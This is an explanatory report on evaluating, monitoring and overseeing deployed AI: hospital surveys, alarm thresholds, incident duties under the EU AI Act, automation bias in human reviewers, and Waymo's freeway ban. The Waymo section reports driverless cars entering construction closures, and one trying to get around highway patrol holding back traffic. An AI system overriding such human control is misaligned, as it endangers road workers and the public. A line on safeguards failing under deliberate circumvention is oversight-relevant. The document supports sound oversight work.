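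Even the stricter figures may overstate how thoroughly hospitals check their predictive AI. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those surveyed replied, and a hospital could count a brief check the same as a thorough one. A further 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked for bias, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, which use several layers of checking, but it could also mean that each group leaves the work to another.

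A hospital that runs its own test still benefits from knowing what the supplier tested. A federal rule finalised in late 2023 required developers of certified health records systems to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool, including how they had built, validated and maintained it (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). The US health department abolished that requirement in October 2026, according to Pennic (*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). The change was part of a rule that cut 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven more (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026).

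The department defends the rule in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) on the grounds that lighter requirements let more companies enter the market and give hospitals more choice. That may well be true, but a hospital with more products to choose from also needs to tell the good ones from the bad, and it will now have to obtain the test results through its contract. The small and independent hospitals that do the least checking probably also have the least power to insist on getting those results.

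### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

Epic's sepsis model produces one number for one purpose, and a hospital can later find out whether the patient had sepsis. Users can ask a general-purpose model any question, and it can give many acceptable answers, so testers need people to judge each answer. The model may also have abilities that its developer has not discovered.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that the share of hospitals using generative AI, which produces text and other content, rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. About a third of hospitals used AI to summarise patients' charts for nurses changing shift, and about a third had a chatbot for patients.

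Developers usually publish benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes several cases where a small change to the questions produced a very different result:

- Models coped well with a false statement when the question presented it as another person's belief, but did much worse when it presented the same statement as the user's own. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 from over 90% to 14.4%.
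- On a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect.
- Several leading models earned good safety ratings under normal use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get round its safeguards.

The first result is worrying for a symptom chatbot, because patients often already have a theory, such as that their chest pain is only indigestion. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are old models, and newer ones may do better. All three results come from comparing one test with another, so they show that scores are fragile, but not how well a score predicts performance in actual use. The Epic studies come closer to measuring that, but for a much simpler kind of system.

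Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish benchmark results for their models' capabilities, but few publish results on safety, fairness and similar qualities. A public body choosing an AI assistant to summarise benefit claims can therefore more easily find out how well it writes code than how often it leaves out a claimant's medical condition.

The body can make the problem manageable by testing one use at a time. It could take 200 past claims, have experienced officials list the facts that matter in each, and count the summaries that omit any of them. It should include claims in poor English, run each claim more than once because the summaries can vary, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model. If six of the 200 summaries omit something important, the omission rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. This result would apply only to summaries,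 not to advice on whether to pay a claim.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Acceptance criteria are the results a system must achieve before an organisation will use it. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre says these criteria should reflect the intended use and its risks. It also says the accountable person should authorise deployment in writing, giving reasons based on the test results. For riskier uses and general-purpose systems, it also recommends an independent review of the test methods and results. The reviewer can work for the same organisation.

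The employer should set the criteria before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who has already paid for the ranking tool can choose whichever measure the tool passes. If the selection-rate ratio is 0.75, the manager can point out that the interval from the test of 100 applications includes zero. If the interval excludes zero, the manager can argue that the panel found fewer qualified women.

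The criteria also have to allow for uncertainty. After the employer added a recruiter's check, the ranking tool wrongly rejected four people in a trial of 1,000 applications. That is within the limit of five, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about nine per 1,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, the employer could record at most one wrongful rejection in a trial of this size.

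An employer that considers this too strict can run a larger trial, or accept the tool on the estimate of four and record that the true figure may be nearly twice its limit. Accepting that uncertainty is defensible for a tool that sorts marketing enquiries. If the tool decides who gets an interview, applicants would bear the uncertainty, and the accountable person should have to sign the decision.

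## Monitoring and incident response

Tests before launch show how a system behaved when tested. Once it is in use, the people it deals with change, the supplier updates it and staff find new uses for it, so the organisation has to keep measuring its behaviour. Here, monitoring means repeated measurement of a system in use, with set thresholds that trigger action. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, uses the term more loosely for any measurement after launch, which would include a weekly chart that nobody has to act on.

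Monitoring differs from testing, logging and audit. For example, an employer that uses a tool to rank job applicants first tests it on past applications. Once in use, the tool automatically logs each application, its score and what the recruiter did. To monitor the tool, someone counts each week how many qualified applicants it ranked too low and compares the count with a limit. Once a year, an auditor checks whether the employer did this and acted on the results. Without monitoring, a fault can go unnoticed for months even if the logs record it in full.

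### What an organisation can watch

| Signal | Example for the ranking tool | What a change might mean | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of applications with career gaps | Different people are applying, or the form has changed | The tool can get worse while its inputs stay the same |
| Outputs | Share of applicants with high scores | An update has changed the scoring | The new scores may be better |
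| Errors | Qualified people found in a random check of low-ranked applications | The tool is missing more good applicants | Checking takes time, and checkers make mistakes |
| Overrides | How often recruiters depart from the ranking | The tool has got worse | A fall may mean that recruiters have stopped checking |
| Complaints | Number and subject | One kind of applicant is meeting the same fault | Many applicants do not know the tool exists |
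| Outcomes by group | Selection rates by sex and age | The tool treats groups unequally | Rates for small groups vary a lot by chance |

Inputs and outputs are easy to monitor and available immediately, but they only show that something has changed. Errors and outcomes are much better evidence of harm, but they arrive later and are harder to collect. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review of AI in hospitals, adds useful signals that fall between these two groups, including the number of alerts, how long staff take to respond to them, and gaps in the data.

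Complaints deserve more attention than they usually get. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations to review them together, because ten complaints about career gaps may have one cause. But a lack of feedback is weak evidence that a system works. Experts at the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

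### How systems drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. A recession might bring the employer many more applicants with career gaps, so that a fault that once affected few people now affects many. Job titles might change meaning, so that words that once indicated a strong candidate no longer do. The supplier might replace the underlying model. Recruiters might also come to trust the tool and read less far down the list, in which case it does more harm even though it hasn't changed.

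In hospitals, models can get worse when staff record diagnoses differently, when a laboratory buys new equipment or when the mix of patients changes. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, gives the COVID-19 pandemic as the starkest example, because it made existing models unpredictable.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The employer can check whether the ranking tool is right only for the people it hires, because it never learns how good the other applicants were. If the tool wrongly rejects everyone with a career gap, the employer may be pleased with all its new staff, and its records will contain no sign of the error. A bank has the same problem with people it refuses a loan, since it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

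In medical systems, acting on an alert can make it harder to tell whether the alert was correct. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers quickly, the record may show no sepsis, and the alert may count as false even though it was useful. The research that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes correct answers for systems in use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

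The employer can get some of the missing evidence by ignoring the tool for a random sample. Suppose it interviews 50 people chosen at random from the 900 whom the tool ranked lowest, and finds that five are qualified. That 10% rate suggests that about 90 of the 900 are qualified. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 30 to 200, but even 30 may be more than the employer had decided to accept. The method requires 50 interviews, and an interview is only a rough guide to how someone would do the job. This method is harder to justify in medicine, where ignoring a correct alert could kill someone, so a hospital might instead ask a second doctor to review a sample of records.

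### Setting an alarm

Every measurement varies by chance, so an organisation must decide how large a change should set off an alarm. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that one COVID-19 diagnostic model had an AUC (the measure of accuracy used for Epic's sepsis model) of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, but between 0.66 and 0.74 in different parts of that period. The range alone does not show whether the model drifted or its score varied by chance.

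A public body might use an AI assistant to summarise 10,000 benefit claims a week. Officials check a random 400 summaries against the full files, and normally 4% leave out something important.

1. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400), or about 0.98 percentage points.
2. An alarm three standard errors above normal sits at 4% + 2.9% = 6.9%. In practice this means 28 or more faulty summaries out of 400.
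3. An update now raises the true rate to 6%. The officials can expect about 24 faulty summaries a week, which is below the alarm.
4. The chance of finding 28 or more in any one week is 22.6%, so the alarm takes 1 ÷ 0.226 = 4.4 weeks on average.
5. Over the whole 10,000 claims, the assistant meanwhile produces 200 extra faulty summaries a week, or about 880 before the alarm.

The body could catch the change sooner by lowering the threshold or by checking more files.

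| | 400 checked, three standard errors | 400 checked, two standard errors | 1,600 checked, three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries that set off the alarm | 28 (7%) | 24 (6%) | 88 (5.5%) |
| False alarms while the true rate is still 4% | One in nearly 6 years | One in 30 weeks | One in 9 years |
| Average wait once the true rate is 6% | 4.4 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| Extra faulty summaries meanwhile | 880 | 380 | 250 |

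The threshold of three standard errors is a convention from factory quality control, where stopping a production line for nothing is expensive. It seems too high here. The lower threshold gives the body one or two needless investigations a year and spares claimants about 500 faulty summaries each time the error rate rises like this. With a hundred systems, though, it would produce more than three false alarms a week, and staff would probably start to ignore them.

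The body can also combine four weeks of results without doing any extra checks. If the true rate has been 6% throughout, there is a 64% chance that at least one weekly count has reached 28, and an 81% chance that the combined count, out of 1,600, has reached 88.

Small groups are much harder to protect this way. If 40 of the 400 files belong to disabled claimants, an alarm set at three standard errors for that group requires six faulty summaries among those 40. Even if the error rate in their summaries doubled to 8%, the alarm would take about ten weeks on average to go off. For some harms, no calculation is appropriate. If a symptom chatbot tells one person with chest pain to rest at home, the hospital should investigate that case, whatever the weekly rate.

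Rao and colleagues found that practitioners had no agreed way to set baselines or thresholds. This is partly because the right threshold depends on how badly an error could harm the person affected. A standard number for all systems would therefore make little sense, but each organisation still has to choose its own.

### What happens after an alarm

Someone needs a plan for responding when monitoring raises an alarm, and many organisations seem to be weakest here. One workshop participant told NIST that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". When Sharma asked client organisations for their escalation path or the threshold at which they would suspend a system, they often went quiet.

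The plan starts with triage, or deciding how urgent the problem is. The public body would ask whether the alarm reflects a real fault or something else, such as a new official checking more strictly. It would also ask how badly the fault could hurt claimants and whether the assistant is still producing errors. If the harm is severe or hard to reverse, it makes sense to pause the system before investigating.

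Instead of stopping the assistant completely, the body could forbid its use for disability claims and keep it for simpler ones, or require officials to read every file. It could also roll back to the previous version, but this works only if the update caused the fault and the supplier still offers the old version.

Any pause depends on a fallback procedure. If reading a claim without a summary takes an extra 15 minutes, 10,000 claims a week need 2,500 more hours, the work of more than 65 full-time officials. A body that cut those posts after buying the assistant is still allowed to switch it off, but no longer has enough staff to process the claims without it. It could prepare for a pause by keeping some trained staff and deciding in advance which claims can wait.

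Once the errors have stopped, the body still has to correct the old ones. In 4.4 weeks the assistant summarised about 44,000 claims. Roughly 2,600 of the summaries were faulty, and the body does not know which ones. It needs logs to identify the claims, staff to check them again and a way to tell the claimants whose decisions may be wrong. It should also tell the supplier, because other customers may have the same fault. Under the Australian guidance, developers and deployers should report such problems to each other, and report serious incidents to regulators or the public within a reasonable time.

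The guidance also calls it good practice to report near misses, where a fault could have caused harm but didn't. If an official corrects a missing diagnosis without reporting it, a busier colleague may overlook the same fault the next day. Near misses are usually more common than injuries or wrong decisions, so they provide earlier warning. Staff will report them only if reporting is quick and does not make them look careless.

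Some systems should not come back. An organisation can write down its criteria for retiring a system before launch, when nobody yet has a reputation to defend. Reasonable criteria would include:

- the same serious fault returns after a fix;
- the residual risk stays above the organisation's tolerance;
- the organisation can no longer measure the errors, for example because the supplier has withdrawn the logs;
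- a simpler method now works as well.

When an organisation retires an AI system, it has to cut the system's access to data, find out which other systems rely on its output and update the AI register. It should keep the records that people may need to challenge old decisions.

### The EU's rules on monitoring, logs and incidents

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them "on the basis of the instructions for use", so their monitoring may be only as good as the provider's instructions. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, but only the logs under their control. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

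The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for harms that appear slowly. A job applicant may need a year of rejections before seeing a pattern that suggests discrimination, and by then an employer that kept logs only for the minimum period could not reconstruct the rankings. Sharma adds that most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but often cannot prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

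The Act has a separate procedure for a serious incident, meaning a malfunction or other event that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one has to alert the provider straight away, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26, before it contacts the importer or distributor and the regulator. The provider must report to the authorities within the deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*:

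| Incident | Latest time for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate the incident, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Suspending the system is allowed, but a hurried fix might not be.

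Unlawful discrimination by a ranking tool could therefore count as a serious incident, which the employer would have to report. But Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to compare outcomes between groups, and without that comparison the employer may never detect the discrimination.

These duties are delayed until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and the delay could last much longer for systems already on the market or in use by then. Under the amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, the Act will cover operators of those systems only if the design changes significantly after 2 December 2027, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A retailer that keeps an old ranking tool without major changes might never have to monitor it under the Act. The amendment kept Article 73's starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed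 the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so providers probably have little to report yet.

### How many hospitals monitor after launch

The best figures on monitoring come from the 2024 survey of US hospitals that Chang and colleagues analysed. In that survey, 79% had monitored or evaluated at least some models after introduction, and 58% had done so for all or most.

Later papers sometimes report the lower figure as if it were the share of hospitals that do any monitoring. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* says 58.1% carried out monitoring, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* repeats the figure with the word "only". Both papers seem to draw on the same survey as Chang's, so the three publications are not independent evidence.

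Another 18% of hospitals said they did not know whether anyone had monitored their models, which leaves only about 3% that said nobody had. The 18% figure is quoted less often but is more worrying, because if the person best placed to answer does not know, an alarm is unlikely to reach anyone who can switch the model off.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* claims that most clinical AI tools "are never systematically re-evaluated". This could be true even though 79% of hospitals answered yes to the survey, because a hospital could answer yes after checking one model once. The published results do not show how often hospitals checked their models, whether they had thresholds or whether they ever stopped using a model. Comparable figures for hiring tools and benefit systems are hard to find.

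### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, builds and operates its own system, so it does not have the difficulty hospitals have in getting information from a supplier. Even so, on 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Several of the cars had driven into a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

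Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo called the incidents "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). The company says nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It then paused freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By 30 November it had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

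Waymo's overall record looks very good. According to the company's analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, though Waymo was analysing its own cars.

That average is a very poor measure of safety in construction closures. It counts only crashes in which someone was hurt, so a car that drives among road workers and misses them all does not affect it. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, because Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Even injuries to road workers would hardly have changed the average. If human drivers would have had 1,000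 injury crashes over those miles and Waymo's cars had 180, five more in construction zones would reduce the improvement only from 82% to 81.5%. Road workers would bear that risk, while the benefits would go mainly to passengers and other road users.

The average does matter when deciding whether to impose a ban. If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways as a whole, a ban that moves passengers into ordinary taxis could cause more injuries than it prevents. A figure that combines freeways with city streets is not enough to determine this. The regulator made a sensible compromise by restricting only freeways, which removed the particular danger and left most of the service running.

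An alarm on Waymo's injury-crash rate would not have gone off in November, but an alarm on entries into closed lanes would have gone off at the first one. Waymo could also base its condition for returning to freeways on these entries. If its cars handled about 300 varied closures without a mistake, that would show with 95% confidence that they fail in fewer than 1% of closures. At a failure rate just under 1%, a fleet that meets ten closures a night could still drive into one about every ten days.

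## Human oversight

Monitoring often detects a fault only after it has harmed someone. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system, and organisations that use AI for serious decisions often rely on that person to catch mistakes before they take effect. Researchers have tested how well people catch such mistakes, mostly with doctors, and many of the results are discouraging.

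### Three kinds of oversight

| Kind | What the person does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Agrees before anything takes effect | An official signs off every benefit refusal | With a long queue, signing can become a habit |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Watches the system act, and can override or stop it | A nurse follows a symptom chatbot's conversations and can take over | The person has to notice the problem in time |
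| Oversight of the whole system | Decides whether and within what limits the system runs, and reviews its results | A committee withdraws the applicant-ranking tool after a poor audit | Individual errors get through |

An employer can easily mistake one kind of oversight for another. A recruiter who reads only the top 100 of 1,000 ranked applications approves 100 recommendations, but nobody approves the 900 rejections, even if the employer tells applicants that a human makes every decision.

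Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires supervision. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state". Overseers do not have to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this double check for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a false match could do some of the worst damage.

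Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to appoint competent and properly supported overseers but does not specify the kind of oversight. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff to carry out the measures the provider has indicated. Neither provision sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Australia's sixth practice covers all three kinds of human oversight. Besides possible human review of high-stakes decisions, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks for points where people can intervene. Its longer guidance adds oversight of the whole system, including a named role to manage a shutdown.

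### The argument for a human reviewer

The usual argument is that AI makes mistakes, but a competent person who checks each output will stop those mistakes from reaching anyone. For this to make a high-stakes use safe, the reviewer must:

- be able to spot the system's errors;
- have enough time and information to check;
- be willing to disagree with the system;
- have the authority to do so;
- introduce fewer errors than they remove.

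In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms. A department might reject a tool that wrongly refuses benefits in one case in 20, then accept the same tool because an official will review each refusal. If the review catches few of these errors, claimants are little safer, and the official may take the blame.

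Green's first claim is about what people can do, so experiments can test it.

### Whether reviewers spot errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It has two forms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026): people overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. Most of the recent medical experiments test the second form.

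Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

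Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 20).

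That average covers all six cases, so if the three unaltered cases were unaffected, the fall in the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison was with doctors who had good AI advice, not doctors working alone, so some of the gap may come from losing useful help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a better test for automation bias from an earlier review, which is to count how often someone judges a case correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer.

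A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology took roughly that approach and found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so those 12 are about a tenth of the cases in which it could have misled anyone. The low total is mostly due to the AI's accuracy, though a tenth is still far lower than the mammogram study would suggest.

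How often a system is wrong may affect how carefully people check it. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half were. Errors are usually rarer in deployed systems, and people often miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target among cluttered objects, as airport screeners do, missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If this carries over to checking AI output, reviewers would be less attentive when a system is more accurate, and the experiments above would understate the share of errors they miss.

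People also cannot easily tell when AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a reviewer's feeling that AI helped is poor evidence that their accuracy improved.

### Time and information

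A recruiter with one hour for 1,000 applications has 3.6 seconds for each. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive, with effects that may depend on the task, though it would be surprising if so little time made no difference. The evidence is clearer on the difficulty of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. An official using a benefit summary can check a date in seconds but has to read the whole file to find an omitted diagnosis.

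Developers often offer explanations as a substitute for this work, with poor results so far. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tried showing doctors the model's written reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, doctors' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning didn't help. The estimates are very imprecise. The doctors tended to rate the biased answers neutral or poor, so many of them seem to have sensed a problem without being able to correct it.

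An explanation can help a reviewer only if it contains something they can check. A recruiter who is told that a candidate was "marked down for an 18-month gap in employment" can look at the gap and disagree. A coloured map of the parts of an image that influenced the model does little to help a doctor judge whether the model is right.

### Willingness and authority to disagree

Evidence from outside medicine is more encouraging about people's willingness to disagree with AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched for candidates themselves, AI recommendations alone, and recruiters who reviewed the recommendations. On a score of how evenly each treated men and women, where higher is fairer, the AI alone reached at most 0.699, recruiters reviewing its recommendations 0.791, and recruiters searching unaided 0.813. Recruiters evidently did not just accept the AI's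 recommendations. Scores were highest when recruiters reviewed the recommendations and then searched for themselves. The score does not measure candidate quality, so a fair shortlist could still overlook the best candidates.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants, including 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that helped to flag parents for childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually wary. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a medical study by Gaube and colleagues, bad advice reduced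 accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Part of what looks like excessive trust in machines may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some evidence from real consultations. Researchers compared notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients had not, and could not tell the two sets apart. This suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. It does not show that they would have caught a dangerous assessment, because doctors who paid the chatbot little attention would have written the same notes.

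Experiments provide almost no evidence about whether people have the authority to reject a recommendation, because participants are free to give any answer. In an office, an official may need a manager's signature to depart from the recommendation, or may have a target that allows four minutes per claim. Robodebt's lawyers spotted the central error but could not stop the scheme. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well oversight works. However, a wrong answer in an experiment hurts nobody, and some participants would presumably take more care with a real patient.

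### Whether reviewers add errors of their own

Human reviewers can overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases each. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The doctors with GPT-4 therefore lost most of the model's advantage, either by rejecting good answers or by not asking for them.

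Doctors did better in later trials. *AI Consilium* describes one from 2026, by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctor and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. These were written cases, in which someone had already gathered and selected the facts. In a clinic, doctors also have to notice signs themselves, such as a patient's limp.

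Human review can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a public body uses AI to decide 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. An official reviews all 10,000 decisions, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns 2% of the right ones. The review removes 200 errors and adds 190, leaving 490 wrong decisions.

- The official corrects 0.4 × 500 = 200 errors, so 300 remain.
- The official wrongly overturns 0.02 × 9,500 = 190 right decisions.
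- The total afterwards is 300 + 190 = 490 errors.

If 9,500 of 10,000 decisions on claims are right and 500 are wrong, an official who overturns 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones corrects 200 errors and introduces 190, a net reduction of ten. The gain is small because there are 19 times as many right decisions as wrong ones. To break even, the official must be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and here the ratio is 20.

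| Situation | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| The official described above | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| The official corrects 60% of errors | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| The official wrongly overturns only 1% | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| The official reviews only 2,000 risky claims, which contain 400 of the errors | 160 | 32 | 372 |
| A second reader checks the 390 overturned decisions and is right about 80% of them | 160 | 38 | 378 |
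| The AI makes only 250 errors; same official | 100 | 195 | 345 |

A one-point fall in the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn is worth about as much as a 20-point rise in the share of errors they correct. Most reviewer training concentrates on catching the machine's mistakes, and it may leave claimants worse off if it makes reviewers more suspicious of every decision.

Halving the AI's own errors gives the lowest error total in the table, but removing the official's review would lower it further, to 250. If an organisation improves its system but keeps the same review procedure, the review could add 95 errors to every 10,000 decisions.

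The total also counts all errors equally. If the official corrects 200 wrongful refusals and creates 190 wrongful payments, the state loses some money but 200 families get benefits they need, which is a good result. Correcting 200 wrongful payments and creating 190 wrongful refusals would give the same total, but it would be terrible. The body should therefore count the two kinds of error separately before it decides whether the review is worth having.

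Override statistics do not show any of this. In the example, nearly half of the official's 390 overrides were mistakes, but an auditor who saw only the total would take it as proof of diligent oversight.

### Making reviewers better

Most organisations start with training. In the Pakistani trial, participants still showed a large automation bias effect after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Expertise in the task itself seems to matter more. Very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than beginners, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of training level in breast imaging, though in a small sample. Article 14's requirement that systems enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias looks weak given these results,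 because people can know about the bias and still have it.

Another approach is to prompt doctors at the moment of decision, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial's registration, which DecenTrialz reproduces under the same title, describes reminding doctors of the model's baseline accuracy and adding a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. Such a signal depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and showing high confidence in a wrong answer would probably do harm.

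Requiring reviewers to think before they see the AI's answer has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions of this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Making them decide first, wait, or ask to see the AI's suggestion reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked these versions least. There is less evidence for requiring written reasons. If a form demands reasons only for overriding the AI, agreeing with it is easier. It would be better to ask for a sentence citing the file whether the reviewer agrees or overrides, at least for refusals.

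Airport screening machines insert pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. A public body could test its officials in the same way, using claims whose correct outcome it already knows and removing them before anyone receives a letter. If an official catches 40 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The body also needs to plant correct decisions, and many more of them than errors. If an official wrongly overturns 20 of 1,000 correct decisions, their true rate of wrongly overturning them is roughly 1% to 3%, which is only just precise enough to show whether the review does more good than harm.

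Wolfe's result suggests that seeded errors would also keep reviewers alert, because they make errors less rare, but their main use is to measure how well reviewers catch errors. Green proposes that a government agency must show that a form of oversight works before relying on it, and then submit its proposal to public review. Seeding cases takes few resources and can produce that evidence. An organisation that has never tried it does not know its own equivalents of the 40% and 2% figures.

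Adding a second reader can increase the number of wrong decisions. If either of two independent officials may overturn a decision, and each performs as in the example, they correct 64% of the errors but wrongly overturn almost 4% of the right decisions. The total number of wrong decisions rises to 556, more than with no reviewer. A second reader who checks only the overturned decisions does much better, as the table shows, and reads 390 files instead of 10,000. Independence is also hard to preserve, because two people who have seen the same AI suggestion may make the same mistake.

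The best evidence is for selective review, where people concentrate on the riskiest cases. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. High-risk images got two readers and the rest got one, whereas ordinary Swedish screening uses two for every image. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Unlike most of the other studies, MASAI was a large trial in real clinics.

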